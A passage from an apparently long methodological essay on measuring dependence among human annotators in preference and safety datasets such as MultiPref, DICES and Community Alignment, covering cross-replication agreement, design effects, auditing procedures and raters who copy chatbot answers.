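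Jha reports no such baseline, so the 9.2% does not yet measure a difference between experts and crowdworkers. Jha calls the figure a floor because raters tend to be unanimous on easier items. It may well be a floor for how often these particular raters' labels conflict, but it could still overstate how much the two populations differ.

MultiPref's own labels could supply the baseline, using the items on which the four annotators split two against two. Four people can form two pairs in three ways, and only one of these puts the two experts together. If expertise made no difference, the experts would choose one response and the crowdworkers the other on a third of these items. On the rest, one expert and one crowdworker would choose each response. The two experts opposed the two crowdworkers on about 265 items, so chance predicts about 530 items with an expert and a crowdworker on each side.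 A much smaller number would show that the pools differ, either in their views or because one of them is noisier.

To test whether the shortfall is significant, the analyst should shuffle the group names "expert" and "crowdworker" among annotators, keeping each person's labels together. The average annotator supplied 184 labels, so a few unusual people could account for many reversals.

### When a longer ranking would change

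Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbours in the ranking trade places if the difference between their changes exceeds the gap between them. Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. For *K* models separated by equal gaps of *g* points, the published probabilities match this formula:

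$$P(\text{at least one swap}) = 1-\left[1-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{2.6}\right)\right]^{K-1}$$

The six models spanned about 20 points. Ten models spread evenly over the same range would be 2.2 points apart, which gives each pair of neighbours a 19.5% chance of swapping ranks. With nine pairs, the chance of at least one swap is 1 − 0.805⁹, or 0.86. With 20 models over the same range, it is 0.9997.

Jha extrapolates because the formula and resampling of the real items both give 0.28 for six models, but this match provides little support. The formula's figure assumes even spacing, and the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Putting those gaps into the same calculation gives about 0.6.

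Some of the movement is also due to chance rather than expertise. Each model appeared in about 3,500 comparisons, and replacing two raters per item with two others from the same pool would typically move a win rate by roughly one point. That alone would change the order of ten evenly spaced models about 40% of the time, so the exact figure of 0.86 is doubtful. Jha is still right to warn that a stable ranking of six models is poor evidence that a longer, more closely spaced one would be stable.

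### Agreement across replications

Rankings average over items, so they can hide a great deal of disagreement about individual ones. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, developed a coefficient for agreement between raters from different pools:

$$\kappa_x = 1-\frac{d_o}{d_e}$$

Here *d*ₒ is the average disagreement between a label from one pool and a label from the other on the same item. The expected disagreement, *d*ₑ, is the same average when the two labels can come from any items. With one label per item in each pool, κₓ for categorical labels equals Cohen's kappa.

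Noisy raters agree little with anyone, so a low κₓ does not necessarily mean that the pools differ. The normalised version allows for noise by dividing by the agreement within each pool, κ_X and κ_Y:

$$\text{normalised }\kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\kappa_X\,\kappa_Y}}$$

The normalised value follows Spearman's 1904 correction for measurement error. It approximates the correlation that the two pools' item averages would have if each pool had unlimited raters. In the running example, raters correlate at 0.45 within a pool and 0.38 between pools, so the normalised value is 0.38/0.45, or about 0.84.

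Wong and colleagues applied both coefficients to nearly four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur used the same platform and the same form, and most videos had two raters from each city that labelled them. Three of the results show how differently pools can relate to each other:

| Expression and cities | Agreement within each city | Agreement between cities | Normalised | Most independent raters one city could equal |
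|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 12 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 25 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 | 1.8 |

The last column, which is not from the study, treats the kappas as shares of variance and whatever the two cities have in common as the target. The error correlation within a city is then (within-city agreement − κₓ) / (1 − κₓ), and the ceiling is the reciprocal of that correlation. The figures are optimistic because any error common to both cities counts as part of the target.

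Awe has a lower normalised value than sadness but a higher ceiling. Raters in the same city share very little when they judge awe, so most of their disagreement is individual noise that averaging removes. The two cities' labels for contentment are unrelated and probably do not measure the same thing.

Kuala Lumpur had the highest internal agreement of the three cities on every label. For contemplation, its kappa was 0.75, against 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.12 in Budapest, yet its agreement with either city was only about 0.04. Someone who had data only from Kuala Lumpur would have considered contemplation one of the most reliable labels. A city's internal agreement was therefore no guide to whether its labels would generalise. The comparison does not show who was right, since raters in Kuala Lumpur may have applied a sensible rule that the others lacked.

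The normalised coefficient becomes unreliable when raters within a pool barely agree. The coefficient for shame was 2.15 between Mexico City and Budapest, though a correlation cannot exceed 1. The kappa within Mexico City was 0.02, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any estimation error.

Separate pools sometimes agree well. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a domain expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert's average kappa with individual crowdworkers was 0.65, higher than the 0.47 among the crowdworkers. Even if the expert were perfectly consistent, the normalised coefficient would be 0.65/√0.47, or 0.95, which suggests little difference between the pools. However, the check used only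 one expert and 120 items, and it would miss any error that the expert shared with the crowd.

### Groups within one pool

The same comparison works for groups inside a single pool. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides in-group cohesion, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, by cross-group cohesion, measured with κₓ. A ratio above 1 means members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders.

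To test the ratio, they repeatedly shuffle the demographic profiles among raters, leaving each rater's labels in place, and recalculate the ratio after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a more extreme ratio than the observed one. Because each rater's labels stay together, the test accounts for the dependence among them. An analyst could test recruitment channels the same way.

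They applied this to 104 US raters in DICES, who had all judged the same 350 chatbot conversations, and to D3code, the offensiveness dataset:

| Group | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men (DICES) | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Asian women (DICES) | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| North Americans (D3code) | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |

Neither age nor gender alone had a significant effect in DICES. Asian women agreed with raters outside their group more than with each other, so treating them as one bloc would be a mistake. With so many groups to test, some significant results will be due to chance. The ratio for White men remained significant after a correction for this, but the ratio for Asian women did not.

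A high ratio can correspond to a small loss of information, because the ratios look large when both kinds of cohesion are low, as they are here. By the calculation used for the three cities, the errors of two White men have a correlation of (0.218 − 0.173)/(1 − 0.173), or 0.054. The nine White men in DICES would therefore be equivalent to about 6.3 independent raters, and adding more White men would never raise that number above about 18. The limit for North Americans is about 27.

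Recruitment pools may differ less than demographic groups. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), an earlier study of chatbot safety, found that US raters were significantly more similar to each other than to Indian raters. It also found some difference between its two recruitment pools, but not a statistically significant one.

### How much of the variation lies between groups

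Cohesion ratios don't show how far individuals differ within a group. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, estimated both kinds of difference together, using about 101,000 DICES ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 people. Their Bayesian multilevel model gives each rating an underlying score:

$$\text{score}_{ir} = \text{group effects}_r + u_r + v_i + e_{ir}$$

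The term *u*ᵣ varies by rater, *v*ᵢ by conversation, and *e*ᵢᵣ by individual rating. Two cut points turn the score into "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe". The model treats *u* and *v* as draws from normal distributions, which pulls the estimates for individual raters and conversations towards the average. The group effects are ordinary coefficients and aren't pulled in this way, so one unusual person can still shift the estimate for a small group.

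Without demographic terms, the tables list the standard deviations of *u* and *v* as 2.33 and 2.44. These values appear to be exponentiated. If so, they are 0.85 and 0.89 on the model's scale, where *e* has a standard deviation of 1. Raters then account for 28% of the variance and conversations for 32%, close to the model's reported 59% for the two together. With a correlation of 0.28 between one person's ratings, 350 of them would be worth only about 3.5 independent ratings for estimating the dataset average. The recorded labels would be less correlated than these underlying scores, and preference labels would probably be even less correlated, because a strict rater is strict about both responses.

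The group effects depended heavily on the combination of characteristics. In a model without interactions, South Asian raters scored conversations about 1.1 units less safe than White raters, which is more than the standard deviation between individuals. In a model with interactions, the gap was 0.24 for men on conversations from the first phase of data collection, and much larger in the third phase. The third phase contained more harmful conversations, which may explain the larger gap, but most of its raters were also different people.

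In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) fitted similar models to eight safety datasets. Age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity reduced the variance between raters by only about 5% on average. Grouping raters by the cultural zone of their country reduced it by about as much. For the 990 conversations from the first two phases of DICES, demographics reduced the variance between raters by 7.4%.

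Combining that figure with the 28% gives a rough correlation of 0.02 between different people with the same demographic profile. Few other measured values are available to compare with the 0.1 that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk assumed for raters under common working conditions. If the correlation in their example were 0.02, 1,000 people in groups of 200 would be equivalent to about 200 independent raters instead of 48. Demographic similarity is not the same as a shared training session, so the comparison only suggests a scale. These demographic categories evidently do not capture most of the differences between safety raters, and a demographically balanced pool could still share errors that come from its instructions.

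### Models that recognise their annotators

Before preference data became common, researchers had noticed that relying on a few people causes practical problems. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three language-understanding datasets in which crowdworkers had written the questions or sentences. Telling a model who had written each example raised its accuracy on all three datasets, by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

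Models could also identify prolific annotators from the text alone. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one person wrote 24% of the examples, and the model identified that person's work with an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers tested models on examples written by people absent from the training data, accuracy on OpenBookQA was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

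Accuracy could also be lower because the new annotators' questions are harder. To check, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific annotator's examples into the training set while keeping the set's size constant. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that annotator's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had not previously learned the annotator's habits.

Raters who only choose between two responses leave less identifying information in the data than people who write examples. But Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their side of each conversation and also chose between replies, so a reward model could in principle learn to associate a person's writing style with their preferences. Testing the reward model on raters who weren't in its training data, as Geva and colleagues recommend for annotators in general, would show whether this happens.

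### Error or a difference in values

Votes alone can't show whether a gap between groups comes from error or from different judgments, as one DICES conversation illustrates. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, but only 36% of the 25 White raters did. Some of those who called it safe may have missed the reference to racist killings, which would be a shared error. Others may have understood it and thought the reply harmless, which is a judgment about what chatbots may say.

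Extra questions can help separate the two. In MultiPref, annotators also recorded which response was more truthful, more helpful and less harmful. If experts and crowdworkers name different responses as more truthful, someone can check the facts. If they agree about truthfulness but still choose opposite winners, they are probably weighing the qualities differently. A third possibility is that the pools understood the request differently. Zhang and colleagues traced about a fifth of the disagreements they examined to underspecified prompts, such as a request to "pretend" to be a database server, which one response answered with a description and the other with role-play.

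Another approach is to ask raters how members of a different group would answer. If people can predict the other group's verdicts, they have probably noticed whatever that group is reacting to. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, analysed such predictions for political comments on YouTube. Independents predicted Democrats' judgments of offensiveness better than Republicans did. Republicans also agreed with each other more when predicting Democrats' answers than when giving their own. This agreement may reflect a common stereotype of Democrats, so the predictions can contain shared errors too.

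If the difference between pools is error, adding a pool helps more than adding raters to the existing one. In the running example, 0.08 of the shared error affects both pools and 0.07 is specific to each. Ten raters from one pool are equivalent to 3.4 independent raters, while five from each of two pools are equivalent to 4.1. However many raters are added, the equivalent number cannot exceed 4.7 with one pool, 6.1 with two, or 8.8 with any number of pools. These figures assume the pools are equally prone to error. If only the crowdworkers miss a wrong dose, averaging their labels with the experts' gives a less accurate answer than using the experts' labels alone.

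If the difference is one of values, the count depends on whose values the labels should represent. Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups, and 70% of the first group but only 40% of the second prefer a certain response. The population's average is 55%. The table shows how many randomly chosen members of the target population would give an estimate as precise as 100 raters do:

| Where the 100 raters come from | Target: the first group's preference | Target: the whole population's average |
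|---|---|---|
| All from the first group | 100 | 10 |
| 50 from each group | 50 | 110 |

Raters from the first group alone would estimate the population's average at about 70%, and hiring more of them would not correct the error. Sampling 50 raters from each group gives a slightly more accurate estimate than sampling 100 people at random, because a random sample might by chance include too many from one group. But the analyst can count 50 raters towards an estimate of the first group's preference only if they know which group each rater belongs to.

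An average can also hide a minority's objection. Saakyan and colleagues divided raters into four groups by their countries' scores on two scales of cultural values. In most of the datasets that allowed the comparison, they found that a majority of exactly one group would probably consider about 10% of items unsafe. A comment urging the Roman Catholic Church to "wise up" offended all five raters in one group and none of the eight in another. Some groups had only three raters on an item, and the rate fell to about 3% under a stricter threshold, so chance may account for part of the 10%. Shuffling raters between the groups, as in *GRASP*, would show how much. Where the difference is real, more ratings from the other three groups provide no evidence about what the fourth considers safe.

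## What a dataset must record, with a worked audit

Most preference datasets do not record enough information to measure how dependent their labels are on one another. According to Pandita and colleagues, standard evaluations collect three to five labels per item and lack persistent rater identifiers, codes that identify the same person across items. Without these codes, an analyst cannot tell whether 1,000 labels came from ten people or from 1,000.

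### What five datasets record

Community Alignment is one of the largest preference datasets open to the public. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe how 3,603 raters in five countries talked to a language model and chose among four responses at each turn. They made 233,319 choices in all. The table compares it with four older datasets:

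| Dataset | Labels traceable to a rater | Labels on the same item | Known groups of raters | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Yes | 4 | Experts, crowdworkers | None described |
| HelpSteer2 | Not in the main release | 3 to 5, released separately | One US workforce | None described |
| PRISM | Yes | 1 | Countries, demographics | None described |
| DICES-350 | Yes | 123 | Demographics | Experts' safety verdicts |
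| Community Alignment | Yes | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Countries, demographics | None described |

DICES-350, the part of DICES in which every rater judged the same 350 conversations, supports the widest range of measurements. An analyst can estimate each rater's tendency, the correlation between any two raters' errors, and differences between groups. But it contains safety ratings, not preferences. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) excluded 19 of the 123 raters from their analysis, some for working suspiciously fast and some for giving every conversation the same label. Pandita and colleagues used all 123, so other analysts can test how much this filter matters.

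In PRISM, each conversation has one participant, who both wrote the prompts and rated the replies. The data can show that one person's ratings resemble each other, but not whether this is due to the person's tastes or their choice of topics. Because no item has a second rater, the data cannot show what different raters' judgments of the same item have in common.

The main release of HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores, so Jha could not compare its raters. The individual labels that Zhang and colleagues released with *Diverging Preferences* let researchers measure agreement on an item. Linking one person's labels across items would also require a persistent identifier for each rater.

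In Community Alignment, raters judged responses to prepared prompts, many of them shared with other raters, but wrote every later turn themselves. The 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters account for at least 25,820 choices, or 11% of the data. That is plenty for estimating agreement on an item, but comparing countries is harder because raters in different countries mostly worked in different languages.

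Datasets record time less consistently. DICES-350 has a duration and a timestamp for each response, so an analyst could test whether raters' judgments drift together over time. MultiPref records how long each comparison took, but *ResponseRank* found these durations useless as a measure of preference strength, perhaps because raters spent part of the time answering other questions.

The most obvious gap is the lack of planned repeats. The quality checks described for DICES and Community Alignment include none, and Ghafouri and colleagues had to rely on accidental repeats in PRISM.

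### Choosing a target and coding the outcome

MultiPref has enough information for a fairly complete audit. It contains 41,844 labels, four for each comparison, which is an average of about 184 for each of the 227 raters that *ResponseRank* counts.

Suppose an analyst wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two responses. The analyst is estimating a population's average preference over a range of prompts, so neither choice is an error. Each label should be coded as "longer" or "shorter", not as response A or B. Jha reports that MultiPref has 1.78 labels for B for every label for A, and coding by position would mix that imbalance with any preference for length.

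Before seeing the results, the analyst should also decide how to treat ties, which make up about 26% of the labels. Dropping ties measures something slightly different from counting each as half a vote.

### Estimating rater and item variance

The dataset average depends heavily on how similar each rater's labels are to one another. For a choice that splits roughly evenly, a within-rater correlation of 0.01 means that raters' long-run rates of choosing the longer response have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The standard deviation is 7 points at a correlation of 0.02 and 11 points at 0.05.

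These three correlations are assumptions, not estimates from MultiPref. Applying the design effect to each gives the following effective sample sizes, counting only the dependence within raters:

| How raters share the 41,844 labels | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.02 | Correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally, about 184 each | 14,800 | 9,000 | 4,100 |
| A quarter of raters supply half | 12,100 | 7,100 | 3,200 |
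| A fifth of raters supply four-fifths | 6,000 | 3,200 | 1,400 |
| Twenty raters supply four-fifths | 2,900 | 1,500 | 610 |

In each of the last three rows, all raters in the busy group have the same workload, and all the other raters share a smaller one. The last row imitates Anthropic's early data. The distribution of workloads varies a lot between projects. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), 170 people labelled Icelandic blog comments, with a mean of 113.7 labels per person but a median of 27.5. In Community Alignment, the mean was 65 choices per rater and the median was 67, although a few people did far more.

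Even the number of raters in MultiPref is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report 189 raters, with an average of 225 labels each. Using 189 lowers the values in the first row by 12% to 15%.

Published results give only a rough idea of the correlation. Results from the seven readers in the short-story study imply a correlation of about 0.05. The safety scores in DICES had a correlation of 0.28, but they were not choices between two responses. For length, 0.05 may be too low. In the earlier example, where raters had different tastes in length, the correlation was 0.11, which would lower the effective sample size to about 2,000 even with equal workloads.

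Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that MultiPref's raters differ. They predicted each rater's overall verdict from scores on separate criteria, naming a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Predictions from the rater's own scores were wrong 0.6% of the time, compared with 28.8% for predictions from the average scores of the item's other raters on the same 2,707 comparisons. This gap combines lasting tendencies with reactions to particular items and momentary noise, so it cannot be converted into a within-rater correlation.

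Anyone with the individual labels can replace the assumptions with an estimate by fitting a model with random terms for items and raters. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for 12 people who all judged the same 150 items. MultiPref's raters overlap only partly, but with 227 raters and equal workloads, a true correlation of 0.02 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.015 to 0.025. The item term matters because experts judged items in their own fields, and without it a difference between fields could be mistaken for a difference between raters.

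The data are much less informative about particular pairs of raters. Four raters form six pairs on each item, or 62,766 pairs of labels in total, but 227 people can form 25,651 different pairs. Two raters therefore share only 2.4 items on average. The analyst can estimate an average correlation between raters but not a full correlation matrix.

Repeated labels on the same item lower the effective sample size further if the result is meant to apply to new prompts. If we treat MultiPref's weighted kappa of 0.268 as the items' share of the variance, four labels per item add 0.268 × 3, or 0.80, to the design effect. With equal workloads, the range for the effective sample size then falls from 4,100–14,800 to 3,800–11,500. It should fall a little more because the 10,461 comparisons use only 5,323 different prompts. Resampling should therefore keep all the labels on a prompt together.

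Dropping the ties would leave about 30,800 labels. With a correlation of 0.02 and equal workloads, the effective sample size in the first row of the table would fall only from 9,000 to 8,300, because each remaining label would add more to the effective sample size when its rater had supplied fewer others.

### Comparing pools and checking a reference

The analyst next calculates the preference for longer responses separately for experts and crowdworkers, then tests the difference by shuffling the group labels among raters. If the pools differ, the analyst should report both figures, because their average describes a population that is half experts, which is probably not the population anyone wants to study. Two pools are too few to predict what a third would prefer.

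For this target, the best reference is a survey of the intended population on a random subset of the same items. If the target were factual accuracy, someone would have to check responses against sources. A few hundred randomly chosen items would be a reasonable start, since Kohli's estimates for AI judges stabilized with 200 to 300 items.

The expert verdicts in DICES-350 show what a reference can add. They differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations: on 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on 4% the reverse happened. Aroyo and colleagues chose the sample so that about half the conversations already had an unsafe label, so random mistakes would have produced a more even split. Adding raters from the same crowd would be unlikely to close the gap. It is unclear who was wrong, because the experts also write the safety guidelines and may have applied rules the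 crowd had not seen.

### Reporting the result

An audit should report the margin of error as a range and state the assumptions behind it. For a preference near 50%, treating all 41,844 labels as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 0.5 percentage points. Assuming equal workloads, correlations of 0.01 to 0.05, and the allowance for repeated items, the margin is 0.9 to 1.6 points. If twenty people supplied four-fifths of the labels and the correlation were 0.05, it would be 4 points. These margins don't account for any error or preference that all the raters share but the public does not.

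The range applies only to this average. The earlier range of 2.2 to 4.0 independent raters applies to the right answer on a single item.

Dataset creators need to publish only a little more to make such calculations possible. The most useful figure is ν for raters, the average workload of the person behind a randomly chosen label. The largest workload is also useful, because ν cannot exceed it. In Community Alignment, nobody completed more than 249 conversations of up to four choices each, so ν is at most 996. At a correlation of 0.02, the dataset's 233,319 choices are therefore worth at least 11,200 independent ones, before accounting for repeated prompts. If all raters had equal workloads, the choices would be worth about 103,000.

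Reports should also list which raters were removed and why. Removing people with unusual answers lowers the measured variance between raters, whether those people were careless or had unusual tastes.

### Collecting data that reveal dependence

Measuring what raters share requires more than one of them to judge the same item, but this reduces the number of distinct items a dataset can cover. Overlap on some of the items may be enough. With MultiPref's budget, five people could judge each of 2,000 items and one person could judge each of another 31,844. This would provide 20,000 pairs of labels for estimating agreement and cover 33,844 items instead of 10,461. This design would not suit a project that needs a reliable answer on every item.

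Limiting how much each person labels directly reduces dependence. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI assistants handle private information, limited each of its 599 annotators to six samples. Even at a within-rater correlation of 0.05, six labels per person give a design effect of only 1.25. But collecting MultiPref's labels this way would take almost 7,000 people, and training them could take longer than the labeling itself. Community Alignment's raters, for example, each completed ten training tasks. Capping MultiPref at 50 labels per person would take about 840 people and, at the same correlation, would raise its effective sample size from 4,100 to 12,100.

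Recruiting through several channels helps only if the channels really differ. Community Alignment's raters lived in five countries, but they all worked through one labelling platform, read their instructions in English and went through the same training phase. Wider recruitment also takes more work. Raters over 55 often needed help by video call, and the team collected data a second time to reach groups missing from the first round.

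Project managers can also vary the instructions by randomly assigning raters to two or more versions meant to have the same meaning. If the versions produce different preferences, the wording has caused a shared error that a single version would have hidden. But two versions give only a rough idea of how much a third would change the result, and versions that define quality differently would measure different targets.

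Hidden repeats add little labeling work. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting crowdsourced datasets, gives an example with two duplicated questions in each batch of 40, about 5% of the questions. The team in that example discarded batches that failed two or more of five quality checks, 12% of its data. For measuring noise, it is better to keep the failed batches in a separate file, since removing inconsistent answers makes raters look more reliable than they were. Repeats within one short batch may also test memory more than judgment.

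All of this requires rater identifiers, which create a privacy risk. Community Alignment asked people to discuss matters such as religion, family and politics, and the median rater completed 26 conversations. An identifier that links those conversations, combined with age, gender and country, could make some people recognisable even without their names. Random codes and broad age groups reduce the risk. A developer who cannot release identifiers can still calculate ν, the within-rater correlation and design effects internally and publish the results.

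### Raters who use AI tools

Raters who consult a chatbot can make the same mistakes without communicating with each other. Suppose each rater copies a randomly chosen fraction *q* of their labels from the same chatbot, and that people and the chatbot have the same error rate but make unrelated mistakes. Two labels share an error source only if both are copies, so the correlation between raters' errors is *q*². If 10% of labels are copies, the correlation is 0.01 and the effective number of raters on an item cannot exceed 100. The limit is 11 if 30% are copies and 4 if 50% are.

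Using different chatbots would weaken the effect but not remove it. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, the average among Kohli's nine AI judges, the limit at 30% would be 28. A preference that most chatbots share, such as one for longer responses, would also shift the dataset's average without producing visible disagreement.

Some dataset creators already try to keep raters from using AI. The Community Alignment team removed more than 350 annotators for failing quality or performance checks, including some suspected of using AI to write their explanations. That total covers all kinds of failures, so it does not show how common AI use was. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of how people judge posts about well-being, cites 2023 evidence that crowdworkers may use language models to work faster. Its researchers prohibited AI assistance, blocked browser-based agents and excluded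 annotations when the rater had selected and copied the text. They acknowledge that no protocol can rule out AI use entirely. A copying check would miss someone who photographed the screen.

Ordinary quality checks may favour raters who use AI. Many attention checks tell the rater which label to select, and a current chatbot can easily follow that instruction. Copying a chatbot's answers could also make raters more consistent on hidden repeats and more likely to agree with each other, so their labels would look unusually good.

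AI text can also influence raters when the project approves its use. *PrivacyAlign* showed annotators an AI-written comparison of the two responses, but only after they had submitted their own labels, preference and explanation. Keeping those first answers gives researchers a record of what annotators thought before the AI text could sway them.

An analyst can look for undeclared chatbot use by running popular chatbots on the same items and checking whether some raters match them unusually often, though a match is not proof. The three AI judges that Jha tested agreed more with MultiPref's crowdworkers than with its experts, as would happen if the crowdworkers had copied chatbots' answers. But Jha suggests another explanation, also untested, that developers may have trained the judges on preferences from paid crowdworkers.
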